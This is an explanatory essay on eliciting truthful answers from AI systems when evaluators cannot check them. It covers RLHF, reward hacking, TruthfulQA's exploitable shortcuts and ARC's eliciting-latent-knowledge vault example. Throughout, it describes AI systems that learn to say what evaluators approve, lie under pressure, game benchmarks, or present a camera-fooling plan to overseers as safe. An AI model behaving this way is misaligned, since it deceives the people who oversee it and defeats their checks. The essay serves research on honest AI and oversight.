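# Getting truthful answers from AI systems when the evaluator does not know the answer

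## Background: checking an answer without knowing it

A language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for each possible next word from the words so far, and its developers fit those probabilities to a very large body of writing. Chatbots and AI agents run on models that are trained further. In this training, a person, a group or another program judges the model's answers, and an algorithm makes the answers that were judged good more likely. The evaluator is whoever or whatever judges the answers, in training or in a later test.

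This works well for a known question, one whose correct answer the evaluator has or can reliably check. A developer who trains a system on school arithmetic can mark every sum. But an AI system is most useful when nobody already has the answer. People would like to ask whether a long program contains a security hole, or which of two explanations of a disease is right. These are often unknown questions, meaning the evaluator neither has the correct answer nor can reliably check one. Developers can only measure how often a system gives true answers on known questions, but they would like to rely on it for unknown ones. How far success on known questions justifies that reliance is an unsolved problem in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing harm.

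### Training on feedback

A model trained only to predict text rambles. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, before any further training. Asked to continue a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, it correctly named George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and a convention on plant breeders' rights.

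The usual remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method named in Lambert's title. It has three steps. Developers first train the model to answer questions and follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between outputs and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

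People are inconsistent when they score answers out of ten, so developers show them two outputs and ask which is better, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains. The reward model then assigns each output a number. In the common Bradley–Terry form, if outputs A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal rewards give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. Once developers fit these numbers to enough comparisons, the reward model can score outputs that no person has read.

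In the last step, the algorithm maximizes the average reward minus a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from their starting values. The penalty matters because the reward model is only an approximation. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) lists reward hacking and over-optimisation among the method's documented failures. In reward hacking, the model finds outputs that score well without being good, and in over-optimisation, it keeps improving its score after the score has stopped tracking quality.

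Developers have since changed much of this process. Direct preference optimisation drops the reward model and trains directly on the preference pairs. In constitutional AI, the model criticises and revises its own outputs using a set of written principles, and the criticisms serve as the training signal. Lambert also describes a newer stage of training for tasks where a program can verify the result. In each of these methods, the training signal still comes from some judgement of the answer, so it favours true answers only to the extent that the judgement does.

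Let Y be the correct answer to a question and E the evidence the evaluator can see. The reward depends only on the system's answer and E, so for a given answer, Y can affect the reward only through E. If two states of the world differ in Y but not in E, the same answer earns the same reward in both, although it is correct in at most one of them.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an AI weather reporter. The system and its developers read the same reports, which give temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The developers can check an answer about rainfall against the reports. The reports don't include sunshine, so the developers can only compare an answer about sunshine with their own best guess from the other figures. If they guess that a sunny day was overcast, they will reward theanswer "overcast" instead of the true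 answer, "sunny".

Even so, a system trained on feedback might well learn to give true answers, because the answers an evaluator rewards are often true. It might instead become an evaluation simulator, which gives the answer its evaluator would judge correct. The two systems behave identically on questions where the evaluator makes no mistakes.

### Truthful and honest answers

An answer is truthful if it is true, and honest if it reports what the system believes is most likely true. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) separates the two by how an evaluator would check them. When a system outputs "It's a bird", an evaluator tests truthfulness by looking at the sky to see whether it is a bird, and honesty by comparing the sentence with what the system believes.

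The weather reporter can give an honest answer that is false. Friedl and colleagues imagine that the station's wind gauge has jammed and always shows "no wind". Suppose nothing in the system's other information points to a fault. The system then considers calm air most probable, so "no wind" is its honest answer, even though a gale is blowing outside. Suppose instead that the system has learned of the fault and infers a strong wind from the remaining measurements, but answers "no wind" because its evaluator reads the same gauge. If the air happens to be calm, the answer is true but dishonest.

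Friedl and colleagues formally define an answer y as honest if the system's model of the world, given what the system observes, assigns y at least as high a probability as any other possible answer. An honest answer can therefore be one that the system considers more likely false than true. For example, if the system gives rain 40%, snow 35% and dry weather 25%, "rain" is the honest answer.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) adopts a working definition of a model's belief as the answer it gives to a factual question when nothing in the prompt presses it to deceive, provided that it answers related questions consistently. A model with a false belief in this sense is inaccurate but can still be honest. Ren and colleagues argue that many tests presented as measures of honesty actually measure accuracy, so a model can look more honest just because it has more factual knowledge.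 *Representation Engineering* (2023) similarly attributes failures of truthfulness to either a lack of ability or dishonesty. An evaluator who knows the correct answer can see that a model's answer is wrong but may be unable to tell why, while an evaluator who does not know it cannot see even that the answer is wrong.

Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness to honesty as a public standard for AI. Truthfulness requires no theory of machine belief. It also avoids a problem with honesty, which gives a system under pressure to output a falsehood an incentive to come to believe it. Their case is good when somebody can establish the truth. But when the evaluator does not know the answer, honesty has an advantage, because the evaluator could in principle test it by comparing the system's output with what the system has computed internally. How useful an honest answer is then depends on how much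 the system knows.

### Passwords and lottery numbers

Someone who doesn't know an answer may still be able to check one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who writes about the dangers of superintelligent AI, contrasted a password with a lottery draw in a 2023 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (episode 368, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*).

A well-designed website stores a hash of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. For example, the widely used function SHA-256 turns the word "password" into a string that begins 5e884898. Someone who has only the hash doesn't know the password, but can test any guess in a fraction of a second by hashing it and comparing the results. A guess at next week's lottery numbers can't be tested this way. Before the draw, an evaluator can check only that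 the ticket has six different numbers in the permitted range. Training an AI system on that evaluator's approval would therefore teach it to produce valid tickets, whether or not they win.

Yudkowsky describes the general case as a suggester that proposes answers and a verifier that accepts or rejects them. A stronger suggester only helps if the verifier is sound, because otherwise it also gets better at finding whatever the verifier wrongly accepts. Yudkowsky was arguing against the hope that AI systems might themselves work out how to make more powerful AI safe. If people cannot tell a good safety proposal from a bad one, training on their approval selects for proposals they like, whether or not those proposals are good.

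A fair objection is that checking an answer is usually easier than inventing one, and that even a partial answer helps if one can experiment with it. Had the Wright brothers received an incomplete account of how wings produce lift, their own test flights would have exposed the gaps, and they could have asked again. That seems right for wings, but the objection holds only where one can run the experiment and survive a bad result. Yudkowsky is worried about a case in which the first serious failure might leave no chance to try again.

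The lottery is also a slightly misleading example. A fair draw is unpredictable, so the system has no answer to withhold. The troubling cases are those in which the system has the answer, or a much better guess than its evaluator. Friedl and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. The system may observe something that the evaluator does not, or both may have the same data and the system may draw more from it. For example, a drone's software can work out the shape and distance of nearby objects from laser range readings that its operator also receives but cannot interpret.

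### Four kinds of unknown question

Whether an answer is unknown depends on the evaluator and the time, so it is natural to sort questions with unknown answers by what, if anything, would make the answers known.

Some answers can be checked by a mechanical procedure alone, such as a password or a mathematical proof written in a language that a computer can check line by line. A person who could never judge such an answer unaided can use a program that can. But the procedure checks only what somebody has built into it. Software that passes a suite of tests, for example, may still fail on cases the suite doesn't include.

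Other questions, such as which lottery numbers will be drawn next week, who will win an election, or how much rain will fall tomorrow, can't be settled until the event happens. The evaluator eventually gets a reliable answer, too late to help anyone who had to act on the forecast but perhaps in time to grade the forecaster.

A better-informed person could answer some of the questions that an evaluator cannot. Evans and colleagues give the example of a hunter-gatherer who cannot evaluate the claim that birds evolved from dinosaurs, though a palaeontologist easily could. Friedl and colleagues describe an engineer who labels code as correct or incorrect but cannot detect some subtle faults. A more skilled engineer, or the same one given a month, might find them.

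Finally, some questions have a correct answer that no procedure, event or person will reveal. One example is how many starlings were alive in Europe at noon on 1 May 1500, which is harmless because no AI system could work it out either. The cases that matter for safety resemble the palaeontologist's question, but without a palaeontologist who can answer it. In these cases, a system more capable than every human expert reaches a conclusion from more evidence than anyone could read, and no later event will show whether it was right.

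What people can check directly changes over time. Astronomers inferred Neptune's existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but none of them could check the inference by looking until September 1846, when Johann Galle found the planet with a telescope, about one degree from its calculated position.

Researchers most want to know how a method performs on questions that nothing can settle, but they cannot score it on those questions because scoring requires ground truth, the correct answers against which to compare its results. So they use questions that a better-informed person could answer and make sure the evaluator lacks that information. For example, they might use the engineer's code, with its subtle faults already on record. They withhold the record from the evaluator, train or question the system using only the evaluator's judgements, and then use the record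 to count how often the system was right. Questions that a program can check would also work, but they come mostly from mathematics and programming, and questions about future events take a long time to resolve.

The substitution assumes that the gap between a weak evaluator and an expert resembles the gap between the best expert and a system that has surpassed all experts. There are at least two reasons to doubt this. First, experimenters who know the correct answers can try many versions of a method and keep the one that scores best, which is impossible when nobody knows the answers. Second, the experts' answers, or similar ones, are often in the model's training text. On such questions, a system that reproduces what experts would write gives the same answer as one that reports its own best estimate, so the experiment cannot distinguish between them. Their answers would differ where the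 experts are wrong or have no answer.

### Activations, probes and AUROC

An evaluator can use evidence beyond what a system says. Evans and colleagues suggested that developers might one day measure honesty in a more transparent AI with something like a lie detector. Much of the experimental work since then has looked for one in the model's activations, the numbers that a neural network computes internally while it processes a text. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, passes each word or fragment of a word through 126 layers, and each layer produces 16,384 of these numbers.

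A probe is a small classifier that reads a property, such as true or false, from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and treats a high total as a sign of truth. Researchers usually find the weights by running the model on statements they have already labelled true or false. Because the labels come from questions with known answers, what is true and what people regard as true coincide on those statements, and the probe may have learned to detect either. The same doubt applies to the training of the model itself.

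The common measure of a probe's success is AUROC, the "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen true item scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. Suppose a probe gives three true statements the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false statements 0.6 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in five of the six true-false pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

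AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while accuracy also depends on the threshold between "true" and "false". With a threshold of 0.5, the same probe classifies three of the five statements correctly, and with a threshold of 0.3 it classifies four correctly. A probe with a high AUROC can therefore still mislabel many statements if its user sets the wrong threshold, and choosing a good one usually requires some items whose answers the user already knows.

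## The "guess what I am thinking" test

The simplest way to test whether a system gives true answers is to ask it questions the evaluator can already answer. Evaluators mark the system as truthful if its answer matches the one they have in mind. "Guess what I am thinking" is just a description of this procedure. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Guessing the Teacher's Password* describes a closely related problem in students, who, according to the LessWrong Wiki's summary, repeat words that make it sound as if they understand a subject when they don't.

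The test measures whether a system's answer agrees with the evaluator's, and agreement is a guide to truth only when the evaluator is right. An evaluator who thinks the capital of Australia is Canberra will pass a system that gives the correct answer, but one who thinks it is Sydney will fail that system and pass one that gives the same wrong answer. If the evaluator asks which of two untried drugs will work better, there is no known answer to match, so the evaluator can only mark how plausible the system's answer seems.

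### Clever Hans

In 1904 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst ran a controlled version of this test on a horse named Hans. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten of Berlin, had taught him to answer questions by tapping a hoof, and many people believed that the horse could read, add and keep track of the calendar. Pfungst reports in *Clever Hans* that the horse tapped out the numbers on cards with 98% accuracy when the questioner had seen the card, and 8% when nobody present had. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so neither man knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 such sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the experimenters knew the total.

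Hans was watching the questioner. People leaned forward slightly after asking a question and unintentionally jerked their heads up when the taps reached the number they expected. The horse then stopped tapping. When large blinders kept him from seeing the questioner, he got 2 of 35 questions right.

Anyone who asked Hans only questions they knew the answers to would have seen a nearly perfect record, however many they asked. Pfungst exposed him by asking questions that nobody present could answer until they looked at the card a moment later. Making sure that nobody knew the answers took care. In one test, Hans gave the right day of the week for 4 of 14 dates, and the horse's keeper, who had been standing by, turned out to have known those four.

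Pfungst's method would work less well on an AI system. Hans needed to see somebody who knew the answer, but a language model may be able to predict from the question alone what a person would accept, because its training text includes a great deal of what people believe. Hiding the answer from the questioner does not change that prediction. The evaluator needs questions whose true answer differs from the one people would approve, and also needs to find out which answer is true.

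### Answering honestly and predicting people

In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described the same ambiguity in training. He imagines developers who train a system both to make money and to answer questions about the world. They choose questions that people can reliably answer, train the system to give those answers, and hope that it will then report everything it knows. If it bought a stock because it had inferred an upcoming merger from talks between executives, it should mention the merger and the talks when asked.

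The system might learn to translate its own model of the world into ordinary language, which Christiano calls the intended policy (a policy is a rule for choosing what to output). Or it might learn to predict how a human would answer. Both rules give the same answers on the training questions, because people know those answers. On a question that people could not have answered on their own, an honest system would still report the merger, while a system that predicts people would offer the explanation a person would have given.

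Scoring the answers differently does not obviously help. Christiano uses "instrumental policy" to mean any rule that gives good answers only because they score well in training. Under any scoring method, such a policy may start giving bad answers where people cannot tell good answers from bad ones. An evaluation simulator is an instrumental policy, and the answer its evaluator approves may be one the evaluator would never have thought of.

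The blogger Scott Alexander shows how little a list of marked examples determines what a model learns in Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022). In his example, an early language model is asked what happens if you break a mirror and answers that the mirror is broken, while a more advanced one answers that you get seven years of bad luck. Alexander supposes that the advanced model would say the superstition is false if asked about it directly. It gives the bad-luck answer because it was trained to continue text, and texts about broken mirrors often continue that way.

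When asked what happens if you break a mirror, a developer might mark "seven years of bad luck" as wrong and "nothing; anyone who says otherwise is just superstitious" as right, and do the same for stepping on cracks in the pavement. The model could match these marks by calling everything a superstition, including the danger of putting a fork in an electrical socket. Adding the fork to the list rules that out, but the model could still follow other false rules, such as giving the most popular answer on a question-and-answer website. More examples can rule out some of these, but no list of correctly marked examples rules out "say what the questioner thinks is true". If the developer marks even one answer wrongly by mistake, that rule still fits the whole list, while "tell the truth" no longer does.

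Christiano gives two reasons to worry that training might produce a system that predicts the evaluator's answers instead of answering honestly. First, when the evaluator marks some answers wrongly, a system that predicts those mistakes scores better than an honest one. Second, a system that already has to predict people for its main task can reuse that ability to answer questions, whereas it might have to learn from scratch how to translate its internal representations into ordinary language.

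A follow-up from the same year, *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, makes the second reason more precise. It compares an honest program with a mimic. Both use the same model of the world and the same procedure for drawing conclusions from it, and they differ only in the last step. The honest program has to translate the question into a statement about the world and translate the conclusion back into words, which requires a full account of what the words mean. The mimic can treat the question as a string of characters and look for a conclusion of the form "a person asked this would reply as follows". This step is much shorter, so a learning method that favours simple programs would tend to find the mimic.

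A good reply is that a model of the world that includes people must already contain a lot of information about how people use language, and the honest program could draw on it. The follow-up calls this very plausible but describes two cases in which it fails. If the system models people neuron by neuron, there may be no easy way to extract the meanings of words from the model. If it models how people reason in words, including their mistakes, the simplest way to use that knowledge would copy the mistakes too. Christiano's impression in 2021 was that many optimists expected capable systems to generalize honestly, while many alignment researchers doubted that the whole approach could work. Neither argument settles the matter, because both depend on what is simple for a particular training process to learn.

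### What a perfect score proves

Suppose a system knows little and is right 60% of the time. If its errors are independent, it answers 20 questions correctly with probability 0.6^20, which is about 0.00004, or one time in 27,000. A perfect score is therefore very good evidence that the system is not ignorant in this way. An honest system that knows all the answers gets a perfect score with probability 1, but so does an evaluation simulator. Suppose that before the test, an evaluator thinks there is an 80% chance that the system is ignorant, a 10% chance that it is honest and knows the answers, and a 10% chance that it is an evaluation simulator. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the chance of the observed result, then rescales the products to add up to 100%. After a perfect score, it gives the following probabilities.

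| The system is | Before the test | Chance of passing all 20 | After passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ignorant (right 60% of the time) | 80% | 0.00004 | 0.01% |
| honest and fully informed | 10% | 1 | 50% |
| an evaluation simulator | 10% | 1 | 50% |

The evaluator's probability that the system is honest has risen from 10% to 50%, but only because the test eliminated ignorance as an explanation. The odds between honesty and simulation are still even. If they had started at nine to one in favour of simulation, they would have stayed there however many questions the evaluator asked. Friedl and colleagues have since proved a theorem about a related limit on training by feedback.

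When the evaluator makes mistakes, the odds shift toward a system that simulates the evaluator and away from one that tells the truth. Suppose the evaluator has the wrong answer to 30 of 1,000 test questions. A system that always gives the true answer scores 970, and the simulator scores 1,000. An evaluator who picks the system with the higher score, or trains on the score, therefore selects for the simulator.

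Checking the 30 mismatches is worthwhile and might lead a careful evaluator to discover the errors, but on questions that are hard to settle, the evaluator may reach the same wrong answer again. The score alone doesn't show that the errors exist. Another system could also score 970 by sharing all 30 of the evaluator's false beliefs and getting 30 other questions wrong. It would give 940 true answers, compared with the truthful system's 1,000.

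Longer tests give tighter bounds on how often the system disagrees with the evaluator, which is the same as how often it is wrong only if the evaluator is always right. A system that fails 1% of the time passes 300 questions in a row with probability 0.99^300, or about 5%, so 300 straight passes give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. This assumes that the evaluator draws the test questions at random from the same source as the questions the bound is meant to cover. If the evaluator can only mark questions whose answers they know, the test includes no others, and the bound does not apply to questions whose answers they don't know.

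### TruthfulQA

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) built *TruthfulQA*, a test of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. For each question they wrote true and false reference answers and gave a source. They tried their early questions on GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time, and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They wrote the other 380 using what they had learned, without trying them on the model first.

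One question was what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest version of GPT-3 answered "You smash a mirror", which is true but useless. The largest, about 500 times the size, answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. Larger models in the same family were generally less truthful. One explanation is that they had learned to imitate human writing better, including its misconceptions. The best model gave true answers to 58% of the questions, even though "no comment" counted as true, and only 21% of its answers were both true and informative. A person with internet access gave true answers to 94%.

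Because the questions are about misconceptions, the test can distinguish a truthful system from one that repeats what many people say. But a system that predicts what Lin and colleagues would mark as true would look just as truthful, because they wrote the reference answers and judged the models' answers themselves. Even the human score of 94% is the share of one person's answers that they accepted. Another outsider, choosing between a true and a false reference answer to each of 100 questions, disagreed with them on 7. Lin and colleagues suspect, probably rightly, that some of these disagreements were the outsiders' mistakes. But if the reference answers were wrong on 7% of the 817 questions, or about 57, a perfectly truthful system could score no more than about 93%.

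By 2021, Lin and colleagues had already trained a small version of GPT-3 to predict how they would classify answers, to avoid the cost of human marking. It agreed with them 90–96% of the time on answers from models it had not been trained on. This agreement does not show whether the classifier had learned to recognise true answers or the answers that Lin and colleagues accept.

TruthfulQA is still widely used. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) calls it the de facto benchmark for whether language models repeat common falsehoods. But a good score now means less than it did. Many developers have used a multiple-choice version, and in *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on it without seeing the questions. One weakness was that several of the false options were often paraphrases of one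 another, which made the true one stand out.

In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025), the benchmark's developers responded with a version that offers one true and one false answer. They found little sign that models had been exploiting the old format. They also reported that the best model they tried was probably close to human level and that larger models no longer did worse. They stressed that the test covers only a narrow part of truthfulness.

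The new version has a similar flaw. Namjoo and colleagues gave a simple classifier six features of each answer's wording, such as its length and the number of negations, without showing it the questions. It separated true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. According to the project's web page, *judging by the cover*, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that "no" is often the right reply to a question about a misconception. They also cite a small language model that reached 83% accuracy after training on the answer choices alone.

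These shortcuts make even a perfect score weaker evidence that a system knows the answers. If each question is an independent trial, a system with an 83% chance of picking the right answer without reading the question would get all 20 questions right with probability 0.83^20, or about one time in 42. Many of the answers are also easy to find online. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) detected 47% of the TruthfulQA items on the web and found that, across 12 benchmarks, models tended to do better on items that were online. A good score doesn't imply honesty either. Ren and colleagues found that most leading models did well on truthfulness benchmarks but had a substantial tendency to lie under pressure. TruthfulQA can still catch a model that repeats old superstitions, but a good score is weak evidence that a model will answer truthfully when nobody has written down the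 answer.

### Questions whose answers the evaluator secretly knows

The natural fix is to ask questions whose answers the evaluator secretly knows but appears not to know. A simulator that is fooled will give the answer that an uninformed evaluator would find convincing, and the evaluator will catch it if that answer is false. An honest system with the same knowledge will pass.

Mathematicians have tried a similar test to measure AI ability. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own research that they had solved but never discussed in public. They posted encrypted answers and released the key about a week later. The secrecy let them test whether an AI system could solve a problem rather than find the solution in the literature.

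Abouzaid and colleagues tried their questions on commercial models first, knowing that Google would keep the conversations for at least 3 days and OpenAI for 30. To keep the answers to a second set of ten problems secret, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, had contributors run these preliminary trials only on services that retained no data. They discarded two candidate problems at this stage because the solutions followed quickly from published results.

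They then tested four AI systems and asked expert referees to grade the proofs without knowing which system had produced them. At least one system passed on 7 of the 10 problems. On one problem, whose answer had been kept secret, three systems succeeded by adapting a proof that the contributor had published for a similar problem. Several of the submitted solutions reused that proof's terminology and labels without citing it.

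On three other problems, systems found arguments that differed from the human solutions. These would have failed a strict "guess what I am thinking" test, but the referees could pass them because an expert can check a proof without having thought of it. The referees also noticed that many of the AI-written solutions gave the routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones, sometimes citing papers that did not contain the claimed result. Ignorance could explain this, but so could training on the approval of readers who don't check closely.

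An evaluator who secretly knows the answers to some questions can use them to train a system to be truthful, depending on how the evaluator marks the rest. Suppose that for each question, the system has a true answer that the evaluator would find implausible and a false one that the evaluator would accept. The evaluator knows the answers to 10% of the questions, and the system cannot tell which ones. If the evaluator marks those correctly and the other 90% by plausibility, true answers earn marks on 10% of the questions and false answers on 90%, so training favours false answers. If the evaluator leaves the other 90% out of the score, only true answers earn marks. This works even if the evaluator knows only a very small share of the answers, provided that the system cannot tell which ones.

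If the system can tell which questions have secretly known answers, it can answer those truthfully and the others however it likes without losing marks. It might recognise a question from its training text, or from a leak like the one that helped Clever Hans with his dates. It might also infer from a question's content that somebody could have answered it. The First Proof problems, for example, all had human proofs of no more than about five pages in the first set and eight in the second. A question about what a newly designed molecule will do to patients over the next 30 years clearly has no recorded answer yet.

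A simulator might not even need to recognise individual questions. After enough training on secretly known answers, it could learn to predict the hidden record instead of the judgement of the person asking. It would then give the answer that the best-informed person behind the test would have written down. If the record has no errors, that answer is true for every secretly known question, so the simulator would pass them all.

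Alexander describes this objection in discussing a thought experiment about an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. An expert stages thefts that would fool any ordinary observer and labels each one correctly, so a system that predicts what ordinary observers would believe gets these cases wrong. But the system could learn to predict what the expert would believe instead. Its reports would then be false only for deceptions that the expert could not have devised or noticed, and the expert cannot include those in the test.

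## The diamond in the vault: the 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge

The vault and its diamond come from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano founded in 2021. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how developers could train an AI system to report what it has worked out when nobody can check its answers. They call facts "latent knowledge" when a system's predictions depend on them but its evaluators cannot see them. They analyzed nine training methods theoretically and described how each could fail, though they were less sure of some failures than others.

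### The predictor and the reporter

The vault has a camera pointed at the diamond and too many anti-theft mechanisms for a person to coordinate, so an AI system operates them. Its core is the predictor, a neural network that takes the camera's footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera would record next. People can't follow most of the action sequences, but they can watch a predicted video and judge whether the outcome looks good. Developers train a model to imitate those judgements. The system then searches through many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video gets the best score from that model.

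A sequence of actions that puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera scores as well as one that keeps the diamond safe. Christiano and colleagues think installing more cameras is sensible, but they don't want to depend on it. The developers would be using the cameras to protect the diamond from the system meant to guard it, and a capable enough system might get around them all.

But the predictor must contain some information about the trick. Suppose a plan lets a thief cover the camera lens with a photograph of the diamond and steal the real one. A predictor that didn't account for the photograph would predict a video of an empty pedestal. To predict correctly that the video will still show a diamond, it has to account for the photograph somewhere in its computation.

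The developers add a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions in words, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is no, they can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would have worked.

The reporter also needs training, and its labels come from people who watch the videos. The obvious method, as in Christiano's merger example, is to train it only on cases that people can judge reliably. Here, those are cases where a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is clumsy enough to see.

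### Two reporters with the same score

To work out what the reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a set of variables joined by arrows that show which others each one depends on. It also gives the probability of each variable's values, given the values of the variables it depends on. Once some values are known, the network determines probabilities for the rest. The people's network might include a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's network might have no such variable and instead record what is at every point (x, y, z) in space.

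A direct translator would convert one description into the other. It would search the points for the diamond, check which human category those coordinates fall into, and answer accordingly. An evaluation simulator, or "human simulator" in the original, would use only the footage, the actions and the predicted video from the predictor to calculate what a person who saw them would conclude.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: "Is the diamond there?" | Evaluation simulator | Used in training? |
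|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | a diamond | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | an empty pedestal | no | no | yes |
| A thief covers the lens with a photograph and takes it | a diamond | no | yes | no, because people would mislabel it |

Training adjusts the reporter to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its answers are from the labels. On scenes like those in the first two rows, both reporters match every label, so they have the same loss however many such scenes the developers add. Adding scenes like the third would give the simulator a lower loss, because it would copy the mistakes people make when labelling them.

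Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside. They argue that if a training method favoured the direct translator when every label was correct, it would still do so with a few errors. But correct labels alone don't favour either reporter.

The difference between the reporters matters more once the system uses their answers to choose plans. Suppose one plan keeps the diamond safe 90% of the time and otherwise ends in an obvious theft. Another always loses the diamond but leaves a photograph that fools people 99% of the time. With a direct translator, the plans score 90% and 0%, so the system chooses the first. With an evaluation simulator, they score 90% and 99%, so it chooses the second.

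### The builder and the breaker

ARC's research method is a game between a builder and a breaker, and one person can play both roles. The builder proposes a way of training the reporter. The breaker describes a situation in which that method might fail, including how the predictor works and how people reason. The builder then says what an honest reporter would do in that situation, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead. If the builder can show that the situation makes no sense, or that training would produce the honest reporter, the breaker has to find another situation; otherwise, the builder needs a new method.

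The breaker only has to show that the failure could happen, not that it is likely. But the reporter's answer must be plainly false, and the predictor must have the information needed for a better one. For example, if somebody replaces a chair's parts one by one over many years, whether it is still the same chair is too debatable to count. But if somebody secretly swaps the chair for a copy, and the reporter says that it looks the same because nobody has touched it, the breaker wins.

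### Better labels

The staged thefts that Alexander described are one of the builder's early moves. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person might think of. The operator who stages and labels the theft thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits flaw 9. An observer checks for flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates this observer gives the wrong answer and is penalized, while a direct translator answers correctly.

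The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer who checks all hundred flaws. This reporter matches the operator's labels, so it again scores as well as the direct translator. But it would miss an attack that corrupts the camera's memory through some property of transistors that no human knows about.

The builder can then try to teach people what they are missing, with AI assistants that explain evidence, argue about it or split hard questions into parts small enough for a person to judge. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that such assistants work well and are honest. Their counterexample is that gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network by making many small adjustments to its numbers, may acquire some knowledge much more efficiently than people can come to understand it. They compare a future version of AlphaFold, an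 AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a system that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. Training the second system could easily take far more computation.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" seeks a method that needs only slightly more computation than training the system without it, so that nobody is tempted to skip it. Within that limit, the assistants may not be able to teach people everything the predictor uses. A reporter that simulates people who have been taught as much as the limit allows would again match every label.

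A more speculative proposal, imitative generalization, does without the teaching. A program searches for the changes to people's own network that would most improve their predictions, and people adopt the result. They could then label scenes using a model about as good as the predictor's. But the improved network might no longer contain anything that represents a diamond.

### When the concepts do not match

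An ontology is the set of concepts someone uses to describe the world. An ontology mismatch occurs when an AI system predicts the world well using concepts that don't correspond in any simple way to human ones. People who adopted its network might predict every pixel of the video and still not know whether the diamond was in the room.

Christiano and colleagues give an example based on John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At each step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and all other cells die or stay dead. In the example, a whole world works like this, and the predictor tracks every cell. The people in this world see only how many cells are alive in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they explain the changing counts with a list of objects. One kind of object has size 5 and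 moves diagonally, and another has size 13 and moves in a straight line along the grid.

The object of size 5 is a glider, a particular pattern of five live cells, but gliders do not appear in the rules and the predictor needs no variable for them. A direct translator must have the exact pattern and look for it in the predictor's grid to tell whether there is a glider at a certain place. An evaluation simulator would add up the live cells in each block and apply the people's theory of objects to the totals. Many arrangements of cells give the same totals, and the simulator would guess wrongly between them wherever people would.

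Cells and gliders have a neat relationship, but Christiano and colleagues were more worried about networks whose computations have no short description in human terms. In 2021 they thought large language models might mostly use human concepts, but might also do some of their computation in quite alien ways. They hoped that people who saw the right translation would recognise it at once, but they couldn't say how anyone would recognise it for an arbitrary network.

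### Penalties on the reporter

Since the two reporters give the same answers in training, the builder can instead look for differences in how they compute those answers. The developers would add a penalty to the loss for some feature of the evaluation simulator that the direct translator lacks. Because the two otherwise have the same loss, even a small penalty could lead training to favor the direct translator.

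One such feature is complexity. An evaluation simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while a direct translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones. But the dictionary may grow with the predictor, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. In the Game of Life world, the description of an object's pattern grows in proportion to its number of cells, while the people's theory of how such objects behave grows more slowly. A complexity penalty therefore favours the simulator if the objects are big enough.

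A penalty on computation time has a similar weakness. It is meant to favor the translator, which might just look an answer up, over the simulator, which has to work through the human model to answer even one question. But in a predictor with 10 trillion variables, looking up an answer could mean reading a great many of them. The translator's lasting advantage is that it can reuse the predictor's conclusions. This helps only if the training questions are hard enough to slow the simulator's reasoning, and some hard questions don't help at all. For example, both reporters might be unable to read an encrypted message. Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample less conclusive than the earlier ones and left open whether a clever choice of questions could get round it.

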